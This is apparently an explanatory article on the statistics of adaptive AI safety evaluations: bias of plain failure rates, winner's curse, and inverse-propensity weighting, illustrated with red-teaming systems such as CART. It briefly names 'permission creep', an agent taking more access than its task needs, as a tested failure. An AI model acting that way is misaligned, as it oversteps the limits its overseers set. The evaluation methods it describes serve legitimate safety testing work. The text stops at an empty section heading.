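# Estimating failure rates from adaptive AI safety evaluations: bias, heavy tails and adaptive reweighting

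## What an adaptive safety evaluation samples and which failure rates it reports

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something it should not. The evaluator gives the model a series of tests, such as requests it ought to refuse or tasks in which it could overstep its permissions. A judge (a person or another model) marks each response as a failure or not, and the evaluator reports a failure rate. In the simplest design, the evaluator chooses all the tests in advance and runs every one. But testing is expensive, and most tests of a carefully trained model find no failures, so many evaluators use adaptive evaluations, in which earlier results change which tests they run next, or how many.

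Steering of this kind can find more failures for the same money, but it biases the plain failure rate because the amount of testing each kind of failure receives depends on early luck. Statistical corrections exist, but they require an exact account of how the evaluation picked its tests, which isn't available for every adaptive evaluation.

### Forms of adaptive evaluation

The simplest adaptive evaluations work in stages. Microsoft advises red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to start with open-ended exploration, list the harms they find, and use that list to guide later rounds. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Internal teams usually set the first priorities, and outside experts then refine or expand the areas of testing based on their expertise and the results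 so far.

A program can adapt in the same way after every test. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one model writes a test, the model under evaluation responds, and another model judges the response. The default configuration has 12 risk categories, including jailbreaks, hallucination and "permission creep" (an agent taking more access than its task needs). The program first tests each category once, then mostly chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard rule for dividing effort between options of unknown value. For a category with $n$ tests and $f$ failures so far, it draws a random number from a $\mathrm{Beta}(f+1, n-f+1)$ distribution, which spreads probability over the failure rates that are plausible given those results. The category with the largest draw gets the next test. A category with many failures tends to be chosen, but one with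 very few tests has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes.

CART found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts for every model that had this baseline. Zhang and colleagues caution that its failure counts "are not estimates of failure prevalence in deployment", because the policy deliberately concentrates on productive weaknesses.

Other systems adapt the wording and substance of the tests more than the choice among categories. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025), an evaluator model reads questions that the target model got right and wrong, often with the target's reasoning, forms a hypothesis about a weakness, and writes a new question to test it. A judge model rejects 40% to 70% of the proposed questions for faults such as being incorrect or too easy, and a similarity check removes another 20% to 50%. The method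 produces a set of hard questions and a written profile of the target's weaknesses, and was not designed to estimate a failure rate.

An evaluation can also adapt only the number of tests it runs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a package from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a test item, or closes a whole group of items, once the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. It cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% across nine validation settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes a similar approach for safety prompts, because it found that failure estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Stopping rules create their own problem, since the evaluator checks the interval repeatedly and stops when it is narrow enough.

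### Categories, records and estimates

The sampler chooses among categories of tests, such as harm types or families of prompts. Statisticians call each category an arm. The outcome of a test is binary here, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate of a category is the probability that the model fails a test drawn at random from it, and the same definition applies to a stated mixture of categories.

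Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the share of successful attacks in a red-teaming exercise is only an estimate. The quantity being estimated is undefined until somebody specifies a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and a criterion of success, which the judge only approximates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the observed harm rate can change when the evaluator changes the elicitation procedure or the scoring rule, even if the model stays the same. Even with a fixed benchmark, evaluators must choose which accuracy to estimate. The US standards institute NIST, in its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Corrections for adaptive sampling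 address only the problem that the sampler tested some categories more than others for reasons connected with the results. They cannot fix an unrepresentative test set or a lenient judge.

To handle that problem the evaluator needs a record of what the sampler could have done at each step. Write $W_t$ for the category of test number $t$ and $Y_t$ for its outcome. In the notation of Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, the history $H^{t-1}$ is the list of all categories and outcomes before test $t$, and the sampling probability, or propensity, is

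$$e_t(w) = P(W_t = w \mid H^{t-1}),$$

the chance, given everything seen so far, that the next test comes from category $w$. The order of events matters. The sampler sets the probabilities from past data, draws a category, and only then sees the outcome.

Thompson sampling determines such a probability without computing it. Suppose there are two categories with one test each, and only the first test was a failure. The first category then draws from Beta(2, 1) and the second from Beta(1, 2). The first draw is larger with probability 5/6, so $e_t$ is 5/6 for the first category and 1/6 for the second. An evaluator can calculate these probabilities afterwards from the complete history, but not from the final totals alone.

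An estimator is a rule for calculating an estimate of the failure rate from the record. Its bias and variance describe how the estimates would behave if the whole evaluation were repeated many times on the same model, with fresh random draws each time. The bias is the average of those estimates minus the true rate. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and in practice the evaluator has to estimate it from a single run. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

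Coverage is the share of those imagined repeats in which the reported interval contains the true rate. A 95% interval should contain it in about 95 of every 100 repeats. An adaptive evaluation tests a category many times in some repeats and only a few times in others, so an interval can have 95% coverage across all repeats but noticeably lower coverage among those with few tests.

### The sampling goal and the reported quantity

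An adaptive rule is designed for one goal, but the evaluator may later want to report something else. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a company that uses an adaptive algorithm to get as many clicks as possible from many web advertisements, and then wants to know how well each advertisement worked. By then, the algorithm has spent little of its budget on the poor ones.

Safety evaluation has the same mismatch in the opposite direction. A search for the weakest category concentrates its tests where the model fails, but the report may need to state that the model is robust in another category, where the search ran few tests. The report may instead state the difference between two categories, in which case the category with fewer tests will often contribute most of the uncertainty. Or it may give one overall rate, weighted by how often each kind of request occurs in deployment.

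*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) uses separate notation for the target weights and the sampling policy. The target weights $q_1, \dots, q_J$ set how much each category counts in the reported quantity, and the sampling policy determines where the data come from, so the two need not match. With true category rates $p_1, \dots, p_J$, the deployment-weighted failure rate is $\sum_j q_j p_j$.

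The failure rate in an adaptive search can differ greatly from the rate in deployment. In an invented example, a model fails 2% of tests in a common category that makes up 90% of its traffic, and 20% in a rare category that makes up the other 10%. The deployment-weighted rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If a search for weaknesses runs 800 of its 1,000 tests in the rare category, dividing all the failures by all the tests gives about 16.4%. That figure describes the search fairly but is useless for forecasting the failure rate in deployment.

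Reweighting the two category rates by traffic corrects that error, but the search still took few samples from the common category. Even if we treat the sample sizes of 800 and 200 as fixed in advance, that category contributes over 97% of the variance of the weighted estimate.

Adaptive sampling can still be useful. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), in which people compare the responses of two language models at a time, includes a preliminary experiment on identifying the single best model. With probability 0.9, the sampler chose a pair containing at least one model that could still be the best, and otherwise it chose any pair at random. The success rate was 52%, compared with 38% under uniform sampling. The paper also constructs intervals for a different quantity, each model's win rate. As sampling became more adaptive, the coverage of these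 intervals fell for methods that ignored the sampling probabilities but held up for methods that used them.

### Why the sampling probabilities have to be known

The basic correction divides each observed failure by the probability that the sampler chose its category. This works only if that probability exists, is not zero, and is known to the evaluator.

A sampling probability of zero does the most damage in a safety evaluation. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, give an example from recommender systems. There are six possible rankings of three items, and the existing system always shows the same one. The evaluator wants to estimate how a new system would do if it showed all six with various probabilities. Each ranking's weight is its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the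 existing one. That is 0.1 divided by 1.0 for the ranking on record, but for the other five the divisor is zero. The estimator leaves those five out without any visible error, which amounts to giving each a reward of zero. When the same estimator is used for failures instead of rewards, the overall failure rate is calculated as if the model never fails in any category the sampler could not reach.

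Hait's condition is therefore that every category with a positive weight in the reported quantity must have a positive sampling probability. An evaluator who does not yet know what the report will contain has to give more categories a chance of being sampled. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that if the later target is completely unknown, the only safe choice is to give every option some chance.

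A deterministic rule fails this test at every step. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from computerised school examinations to six safety benchmarks. A statistical model fitted to earlier results gives each item a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The program then always picks the unused item that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's safety. Given the history, that item has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Chance in the history could have led a different run to different items, but this does not help, because the correction needs the probabilities on the path the evaluation took.

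This may not matter for Spagliardi and colleagues, who wanted to rank models. Their rankings correlated above 0.90 with those from the full benchmarks, at a saving of at least 80%, wherever that correlation was attainable. But their selection rule cannot supply a failure rate whose interval rests on the sampling alone, because any interval would also depend on the fitted model being right for the new system. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also uses a fitted model to choose questions, but it draws each one at random from a known distribution and bases its claim of coverage on that randomness. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, recommends that researchers who select items adaptively record every selection and state how they calculate the final score.

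When human testers choose tests by judgement, the evaluator knows even less about how likely each test was to be chosen. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers in exploratory campaigns often get open-ended instructions and the freedom to test the model as they choose. This is a sensible way to find risks nobody had thought of, but it doesn't give the evaluator selection probabilities. For example, a tester might spend the afternoon on cybersecurity because the morning's attempts there looked promising. The evaluator can't calculate the probability that the tester would have turned to medical advice instead, and the tester could only guess at it. If the testers wrote a list of tests and the evaluator drew from it at random, the probability of choosing each test would be known.

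Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, draw on survey statistics to recommend that evaluations that report results separately for each domain start from a probability sample, in which every unit has a known and nonzero chance of selection. Conversations that reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's curiosity are usually not a probability sample. The evaluator can try to model how these conversations were selected, but cannot check that model from the graded conversations alone.

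Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the problem with PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and scored every response for satisfaction, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed them as if they were random. At a sampling budget of 5%, the correlation between selection and outcome was only 0.029. Even so, the bias persisted as the samples grew, while the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so their coverage fell well below 95%.

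The PRISM samples were skewed in a fixed way that did not respond to earlier results, so they don't show the effect of adaptivity itself. They do show how estimates suffer when the selection probabilities are unknown, and a red-teamer following a hunch probably selects on something much more closely tied to failure than the 0.029 in those samples. Clever selection may not make up for the lost guarantee. Kawano and colleagues cite earlier work on predicting benchmark scores from chosen subsets, in which no method consistently beat the average of a random subset once the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the predictions, as is the case when a developer tests its strongest model yet.

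Good records do not help if the tests within a category keep changing. Hadad and colleagues assume that the potential outcomes of successive tests are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so that failures in test 20 and test 180 are evidence about the same rate. CART fits this assumption poorly. An analyst with its full log could reconstruct the Thompson sampling probabilities and set aside the opening pass through the categories, whose order does not depend on results. But the model that writes the tests sees earlier results and builds on them, so the "permission creep" tests in round 900 are different from those in round 20, and quite possibly harder. Task elicitation is designed to move towards harder questions. For systems like these, the corrected failure rate is at best an average over the tests the program happened to write.

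### The running example

Suppose an evaluator can run 200 tests on two families of prompts, A and B. The model fails 10% of the tests in each family, but the evaluator doesn't know this. For each of the first 100 tests, the evaluator flips a fair coin to choose the family. The evaluator then compares the two observed failure rates and draws each of the remaining 100 tests from the family with the higher rate with probability 0.9, and from the other with probability 0.1. If the rates are tied, a coin flip decides which family is assigned the 0.9 probability. These probabilities stay fixed for the remaining tests. Hadad and colleagues open with a similar design, but with normally distributed outcomes instead of passes and failures.

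The evaluation aims to sample more from the weaker family, but it reports A's failure rate regardless of how the two families compared at the halfway point, after the first 100 tests. A is "leading" if its observed failure rate was the higher one at that point and "trailing" if it was the lower.

| | Sampling probability of A, tests 1–100 | Sampling probability of A, tests 101–200 | Expected number of tests of A |
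|---|---|---|---|
| A leading | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 140 |
| A trailing | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 60 |

The true rates are equal, so chance alone determines which family leads, and over many repeats A leads half the time. This design is mild for an adaptive one because it adapts only once, the evaluator knows every sampling probability, none of those probabilities falls below 0.1, and the families stay the same throughout. For comparison, 100 tests of A fixed in advance would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 100}$, or 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

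## Using the plain failure rate: the direction and size of its bias

The plain failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. An evaluator can calculate it over all the tests or separately for each category, and adaptive sampling biases the two figures for different reasons. A search that concentrates on weak categories makes the overall rate too high, but tends to make the rate within a single category slightly too low.

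### Pooling the categories

In the earlier example of a common and a rare category, the pooled rate was 16.4% against a true 3.8%, because the rare category had 80% of the tests but only 10% of the traffic. In general, the error is the sum over categories of (share of tests − share of traffic) × failure rate. In the example, this is 0.7 × 20% − 0.7 × 2% = 12.6 percentage points. A fixed 80/20 split would give the same error, and running more tests in the same proportions would not reduce it. Weighting each category's failure rate by its share of traffic removes this error, but any bias in the category rates carries over to the total.

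In the running example, each of the 200 tests has a 10% chance of failing, whichever family it comes from. There is therefore no pooling error, but A's own failure rate is still biased.

### Why a category's own rate comes out low

This bias can appear with as few as three tests. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) considers a sampler that tests each of two categories once, then runs a third test in whichever had the higher failure rate, choosing the first category if they tie. Suppose both categories have a true failure rate of 10%. If the second category passes its first test, it gets no further test and its measured rate stays at 0%. If it fails and the first category passes, it gets another test, which will probably pass and lower its measured rate from 100% to 50%. The second category's measured rate is therefore too low on average, because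 the sampler often retests it after a failure but never after a pass.

Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the true rates. The bias of the second category's plain rate is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1),$$

which is −4.05 percentage points when both rates are 10%. The first category's bias is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$, or −0.45 points. The only difference between the categories is the tie-breaking rule, which gives the first one a third test after two passes.

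Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never positive under two conditions, for any number of categories and any fixed number of tests. The first, which they call Exploit, is that a sampler that would choose a category given the record so far would still choose it if that category's average were higher and everything else were the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the sampler does not choose a category, that category's results do not affect which other category it chooses. With only two categories, Exploit is enough. The bias is zero only if the number of tests in a category does not depend on that category's results.

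The proof applies the logic of the three-test case to one category partway through testing, with the results of all the other categories held fixed. If the category's average so far is above the true value, Exploit is more likely to test it again, and further tests pull the average back towards the true value. If the average is below the true value, further tests are less likely, so the low average tends to persist.

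The theorem concerns averages of the outcome the sampler is designed to find, which in most of the statistical literature is a reward, such as a click or a successful treatment. In a search for weaknesses, that outcome is a failure, so negative bias makes the model look safer than it is. The bias would be positive if the sampler favored categories with few failures.

Many standard rules satisfy the conditions, including Thompson sampling, which CART uses to choose among risk categories. Nie and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with five normally distributed categories and 100 draws, and found that at least three of the five averages were below their true values in 67% of trials. The bias can also persist under a greedy rule, which always samples the category with the higher average, because the rule can permanently stop sampling a category after a few low results. With two categories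 whose outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was −0.29 after 8 draws and still −0.2 after 1,000. A rule that chose at random 10% of the time had almost no bias in long runs.

### How stopping and choosing change the sign

Besides adaptive sampling, results can influence a reported rate by affecting when the evaluation ends or which category is reported. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) call these adaptive stopping and adaptive choosing in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* They call a rule "optimistic" if a higher result in a category makes the rule sample that category more, stop sooner or choose that category more readily. On its own, optimistic sampling biases the average downwards, while optimistic stopping or optimistic choosing biases it upwards.

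For sampling and stopping, a short formula shows why. Let $F$ be the number of failures in a category with true rate $p$, $N$ the number of tests, and $\hat p = F/N$ the plain rate. Every test fails with probability $p$, whatever came before, so the expected number of failures is $p$ times the expected number of tests: $E[F] = p\,E[N]$. Since $F = \hat p N$, the definition of covariance gives

$$E[\hat p] - p = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p, N)}{E[N]}.$$

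If high observed rates go with many tests, the bias is negative. If they go with few tests, it is positive.

Stopping at the first failure is an extreme case of letting the results decide when testing ends. The plain rate is then 1 divided by the number of tests, and its average is $p\log(1/p)/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true failure rate. If the true rate is 10%, the plain rate averages 25.6%, an overstatement of more than 15 percentage points.

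Shin and colleagues show that when an evaluator tests two categories alternately and stops once the first looks clearly worse than the second, the first category's average is biased upwards and the second's downwards, so the reported difference is too large. Stopping when an interval is narrow enough, as Pilditch's package does, can bias the plain rate downwards. For failure rates below one half, the usual intervals are narrower when the observed rate is lower, so the evaluation tends to stop early after a run of passes, and the downward bias then follows from the covariance formula. Keeping the interval itself valid under such a rule is a separate problem, which calls for confidence sequences.

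When an evaluation combines all three kinds of adaptivity, the direction of the overall bias depends on the algorithm. The lil'UCB algorithm, which looks for the category with the highest mean, adapts its sampling, stopping and choice of category to the data. Shin and colleagues prove that the average for the chosen category is always biased upwards.

The sign of the bias describes the average over all possible outcomes of the evaluation, and it can differ among runs that end in a particular way. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of a company that tests prototypes of a service and keeps those whose average revenue rises above a set threshold before the test period ends. A prototype's average revenue is biased upwards over all runs, but downwards among the runs in which the company discards it.

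In a safety evaluation, the equivalent would be a rule that flags a category as soon as its observed failure rate crosses a threshold, and clears it if the budget runs out first. The observed rates of cleared categories would be too low on average, even though the rule overstates failure rates overall. An evaluator who knew only about the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the cleared categories were even safer than they looked.

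### The bias in the running example

The bias of A's plain rate is easy to derive if the number of tests in each stage is fixed at its expected value. Each family then has 50 tests in the first stage, and A ends with a total of 140 tests if it leads at the halfway point or 60 if it trails.

Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the numbers of failures in the first 50 tests of families A and B, each with an expected value of 5. The second-stage tests are fresh draws with a failure rate of 10%, so they add no error on average. Given the first stage, the expected error of A's final rate is $(F_A - 5)/N$, where $N$ is A's total number of tests, either 140 or 60.

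Now write $D$ for the average of $F_A - 5$ over all runs, counting the runs where A trails as zero. The average of $F_A - 5$ over all runs is 0, so the trailing runs must contribute $-D$. The bias is

$$\frac{D}{140} - \frac{D}{60} = -\left(\frac{1}{60} - \frac{1}{140}\right) D.$$

Because the families are identical, the leader is on average as far above 5 as the trailing family is below it, so each is half the gap from 5. A leads in half the runs, which gives $D = \tfrac{1}{4}E|F_A - F_B|$. The expected gap is about 2.37 failures, so $D$ is about 0.59 and the bias is −0.0095 × 0.59, or about −0.6 percentage points.

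| | Average failures in first 50 tests of A | Total tests of A | Average total failures | Average plain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading | 6.2 | 140 | 15.2 | 10.8% |
| A trailing | 3.8 | 60 | 4.8 | 8.0% |

The two outcomes are equally likely, so the plain rate averages 9.4%. Yet the table shows 20 failures in 200 tests, which is exactly 10%. The average of the two rates is too low because it gives the trailing and leading runs equal weight, although the trailing run has fewer than half as many tests.

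The overall bias is small, but the errors within each group of runs are larger. A's rate is about 0.8 points too high in runs where A leads and 2.0 points too low in runs where it trails. An evaluator who reports a low rate for the family that the sampler tested less often should therefore be concerned about the 2.0-point underestimate.

The standard error of A's rate is a little over 3 percentage points, so the overall bias is less than a fifth of the standard error and makes up about 3% of the mean squared error. Most of the accuracy lost to adaptive sampling in this example is lost because the number of tests A gets varies. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, measure this effect with an effective sample size, defined as 1 divided by the average of $1/N$. A gets 100 tests on average, but its effective sample size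 is 84.

Their general bounds on the bias shrink with the square root of the effective sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also show that a large expected number of tests does not guarantee a small bias. In one of their examples, the sampler permanently stops testing a category if its first result is extreme. The expected number of tests in that category grows without limit as the experiment gets longer, but in a fixed share of runs the estimate stays at that first extreme value. This cannot happen in the running example, because neither family's sampling probability falls below 0.1.

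### How slowly the bias shrinks when categories are tied

The running example adapts only once. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, study samplers that adapt after every test, and calculate the bias itself where earlier work had mostly given its sign or an upper bound. Their main case is UCB1, a standard rule that gives each category a score,

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}},$$

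where $\hat p$ is the category's average so far, $n$ its number of tests and $t$ the total number. The category with the highest score gets the next test. The second term is a bonus for categories with few tests, which keeps the rule from abandoning any of them.

The size of the bias depends on where a category stands among the others. In a search for failures, the "best" category is the one that fails most. If there is a single such category, it ends up with nearly all the tests and its bias is negligible. If several are tied, small differences in luck keep shifting tests from one to another, so results and sample sizes remain correlated. For $m$ tied categories whose outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias divided by the standard error is approximately

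$$-2\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log T}}$$

after $T$ tests in total. It shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. For two families that both fail 10% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.3, and the formula gives a bias of about 0.09 standard errors after 200 tests and 0.07 after 20,000. A hundred times as much testing removes only about a quarter of the relative bias.

For a category that fails less often than the worst one, Wang and colleagues find a bias on the order of the squared standard error. UCB1 gives such a category only on the order of $\log T$ tests, so its standard error also falls very slowly. Measured in standard errors, its bias shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ rate. For this category, the small number of tests is a bigger problem than the bias, whereas a tied category can have thousands of tests and still have a noticeable bias.

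More exploration reduces the bias but runs more tests on categories with fewer failures. UCB1 also picks each category deterministically from the history, so corrections that divide by the sampling probability cannot be used. Wang and colleagues propose adding back the predicted shift, which requires knowing $\sigma$ and how many categories are tied.

### One-sided and two-sided conclusions

A small downward bias affects a claim of safety more than it affects an ordinary 95% interval. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a failure rate is below some limit when the true rate is exactly at the limit. A one-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly support the claim in 5% of repeats, but downward bias makes this error more frequent. The opposite test, for a rate above the limit, gives fewer false alarms than it should. A two-sided test, which corresponds to the 95% interval, combines both kinds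 of error. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the extra rejections on one side roughly cancel the missing ones on the other.

Wang and colleagues calculate an example with three tied categories, 1,000 tests under UCB1 and a standard deviation of 0.99. The lower one-sided test rejects 6.8% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. With 10,000 tests, the rejection rate is still about a third higher than the nominal rate. At the 1% level with 1,000 tests, it is almost 50% higher than it should be. The two-sided test has no error of this order.

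The proof assumes normally distributed outcomes, and the chosen standard deviation is high for a safety test, since the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail outcome can't exceed 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula would give about 5.9%.

The running example shows the same pattern. If the errors are treated as normal and the variance as known, the lower one-sided test rejects in about 5.6% of repeats and the upper one in about 4.4%, while the two-sided 95% interval keeps its coverage. But in runs where A trails, the whole interval lies below the true rate about 4.9% of the time and above it only about 0.1% of the time. Correct two-sided coverage therefore doesn't ensure that the upper end of the interval is reliable as a safety limit on its own.

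### The winner's curse

So far the reported category has mostly been fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead reports whichever category or prompt had the highest result, the figure is usually too high, even if every candidate had the same number of tests. Nie and colleagues point out that this effect, called the winner's curse, is compatible with their theorem. Different categories can win in different runs, and each category's average over all runs can still be too low.

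In safety work, the direction of the bias depends on what the evaluator selects for. A red team that tries 50 attack prompts and reports the success rate of the most successful one will tend to overstate how often that prompt works, while a developer who tries 50 system prompts and reports the failure rate of the safest one will tend to understate how often it fails.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure the effect for benchmark scores, where higher is better. In their simulation, every candidate prompt for both systems has the same true score of 59.6%. System B reports its best score from 3 prompts on 500 test items, while system A reports its best from between 3 and 50 prompts.

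| Prompts tried for A | Bias of A's best score (points) | How often A appears better than B | Bias after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.5 | 48.3% | −0.2 |
| 5 | +2.3 | 62.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | +3.1 | 76.4% | +0.1 |
| 20 | +3.7 | 86.3% | +0.1 |
| 50 | +4.0 | 94.0% | −0.3 |

With 50 prompts against 3, the system that searched harder almost always appears better, although there is no difference to find.

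Their correction, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of candidates after the search has ended and takes a pool of test items that the search did not use. It repeatedly splits this pool in two, uses one part to give higher weights to the better candidates, and scores the weighted mixture on the other part. The final estimate is the average score over the splits. SIREN weights the candidates instead of picking a single winner because the winner can change from split to split when two candidates are close. In a test of such near-ties, nominal 95% intervals based on a single winner covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the weighted version.

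The results on real models support the correction less strongly. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, averaged within each combination of subject and search method. But that reference is the score of the weighted mixture, which differs from the score of the single best prompt. When they compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the mean absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN.

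The weighting in those experiments was also very mild. A candidate that scored 10 points higher than another got only about 1.1 times the other's weight, so the estimate was close to a plain average over the shortlist. Such an estimate is of limited use to a developer who intends to deploy only the best prompt.

A simpler remedy is to estimate the failure rate only from tests run after the halfway point. In the running example, the leading family's observed rate averages about 12.4% at halfway and 10.8% once its 90 further tests are included. Those 90 tests alone give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. The trailing family has only 10 new tests, so its standard error is about 9.5 points.

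Nie and colleagues tried avoiding this imbalance by drawing twice at each step, using one result to steer the sampler and the other only for estimation. This removed the bias, but in their short experiments the mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than the plain average's for the same total number of draws. A likelihood correction that accounts for how the sampler made each choice did better, although it requires adding random noise to the sampling rule before the evaluation begins.

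## Dividing by the sampling probability: no bias, but an erratic variance

An evaluator who recorded the sampling probabilities can remove the bias of the plain rate without discarding any tests, by dividing each failure by the sampling probability of its category. If a category had a 10% chance of supplying the next test and the model failed that test, the failure counts as ten. The estimate is right on average, but it is much more precise in some runs than in others, and the usual intervals do not account for that.

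### The IPW and AIPW terms

Take one category with true failure rate $p$. Let $I_t$ be 1 if test $t$ came from that category and 0 otherwise, and let $e_t$ be the category's sampling probability at that point. The inverse-propensity-weighted (IPW) term for test $t$ is

$$\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{IPW}} = \frac{I_t}{e_t}\,Y_t.$$

Each test's term is zero unless the test came from the category and the model failed it. The IPW estimate is the average of these terms over all $T$ tests, including those from other categories.

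The augmented version (AIPW) starts from a prediction $m_t$ of the outcome, which the evaluator makes from earlier results only:

$$\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{AIPW}} = m_t + \frac{I_t}{e_t}\,(Y_t - m_t).$$

Every term includes the prediction. When the sampler tests the category, the term also includes the prediction's error divided by $e_t$. Setting $m_t = 0$ gives the IPW term. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues used the category's average up to the previous test as the prediction.

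The proof that both terms have the right mean takes two lines. Given the history, $e_t$ and $m_t$ are fixed numbers, and the sampler draws the category without seeing the outcome, so $E[I_t Y_t \mid H^{t-1}] = e_t\,p$. Therefore

$$E\big[\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{IPW}} \mid H^{t-1}\big] = \frac{e_t\,p}{e_t} = p, \qquad E\big[\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{AIPW}} \mid H^{t-1}\big] = m_t + \frac{e_t\,(p - m_t)}{e_t} = p.$$

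The prediction cancels, so even a bad prediction cannot bias the estimate. Each term has mean $p$ when averaged over all possible histories, so the sum of the terms divided by $T$ also has mean $p$.

That last step works because $T$ is fixed in advance, whereas the plain rate's divisor, the number of tests in the category, depends on the results. Some analysts divide by the sum of the $I_t/e_t$ instead of $T$, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% but means it is no longer exactly unbiased. The proof also fails if when the evaluation stops depends on the results, because $T$ is then random too.

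In the running example, the IPW estimate of A's failure rate averages exactly 10% over all runs, but not within the runs where A leads or those where it trails. With the stage sizes again fixed at their expected values, the first 100 tests give an average of 12.4% when A leads and 7.6% when it trails, while the second 100 give 10% in both cases. The full estimate therefore averages 11.2% when A leads and 8.8% when it trails, so an evaluator who sees that A trailed should expect the estimate to be about 1.2 points too low.

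### Why the estimate has heavy tails

Given the history, the variance of an IPW term is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\Gamma_t^{\mathrm{IPW}} \mid H^{t-1}\big) = \frac{p}{e_t} - p^2.$$

With $p$ = 10%, this variance is 0.19 when the sampling probability is 0.5, about 0.10 when it is 0.9, and 0.99 when it is 0.1. An AIPW term whose prediction is exactly right has variance $p(1-p)/e_t$, which is 0.18, 0.10 and 0.90 for the same sampling probabilities. Adding up the variances over the 200 tests, dividing by $200^2$ and taking the square root gives an approximate standard error for each kind of run.

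| | Sum of IPW conditional variances | IPW standard error (points) | AIPW standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading | 29.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| A trailing | 118.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| All runs | 73.6 (average) | 4.3 | 4.1 |

The figures for leading and trailing runs are approximate because they don't account for how luck in the first 100 tests decided whether a run was leading or trailing. The figures for all runs are exact. The errors of different terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the average of the summed conditional variances.

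Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, write the overall variance in terms of the average inverse sampling probability, $E[1/e_t]$, which makes it easy to see how adapting increases the variance. In the second half of the running example, A's sampling probability averages 0.5, but its inverse averages 5.6. If the probability had stayed at 0.5 throughout, the inverse would have been 2 and the IPW standard error would have been 3.1 points instead of 4.3.

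If the evaluator only wants an accurate estimate, the plain rate is the better choice. It had a bias of 0.6 points and a standard error of a little over 3. The IPW estimate has no bias, but its mean squared error is roughly 70% higher.

The extra variance comes almost entirely from the trailing runs. In the second half of these runs, the sampler is expected to test A only about 10 more times and find about one failure, and each failure adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. About 37% of trailing runs have no second-half failure of A, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. When A leads, each second-half failure adds only 0.6 points.

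Over many repeats, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of two distributions, a narrow one for the leading runs and a wide one for the trailing runs. A single normal curve with the overall standard error of 4.3 points fits neither. If both parts of the mixture were normal, errors larger than three overall standard errors would occur in about 0.9% of runs, compared with 0.3% for a single normal distribution. A more aggressive sampler makes this worse, because a failure sampled with probability 0.01 counts as 100 failures.

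### When the variance settles

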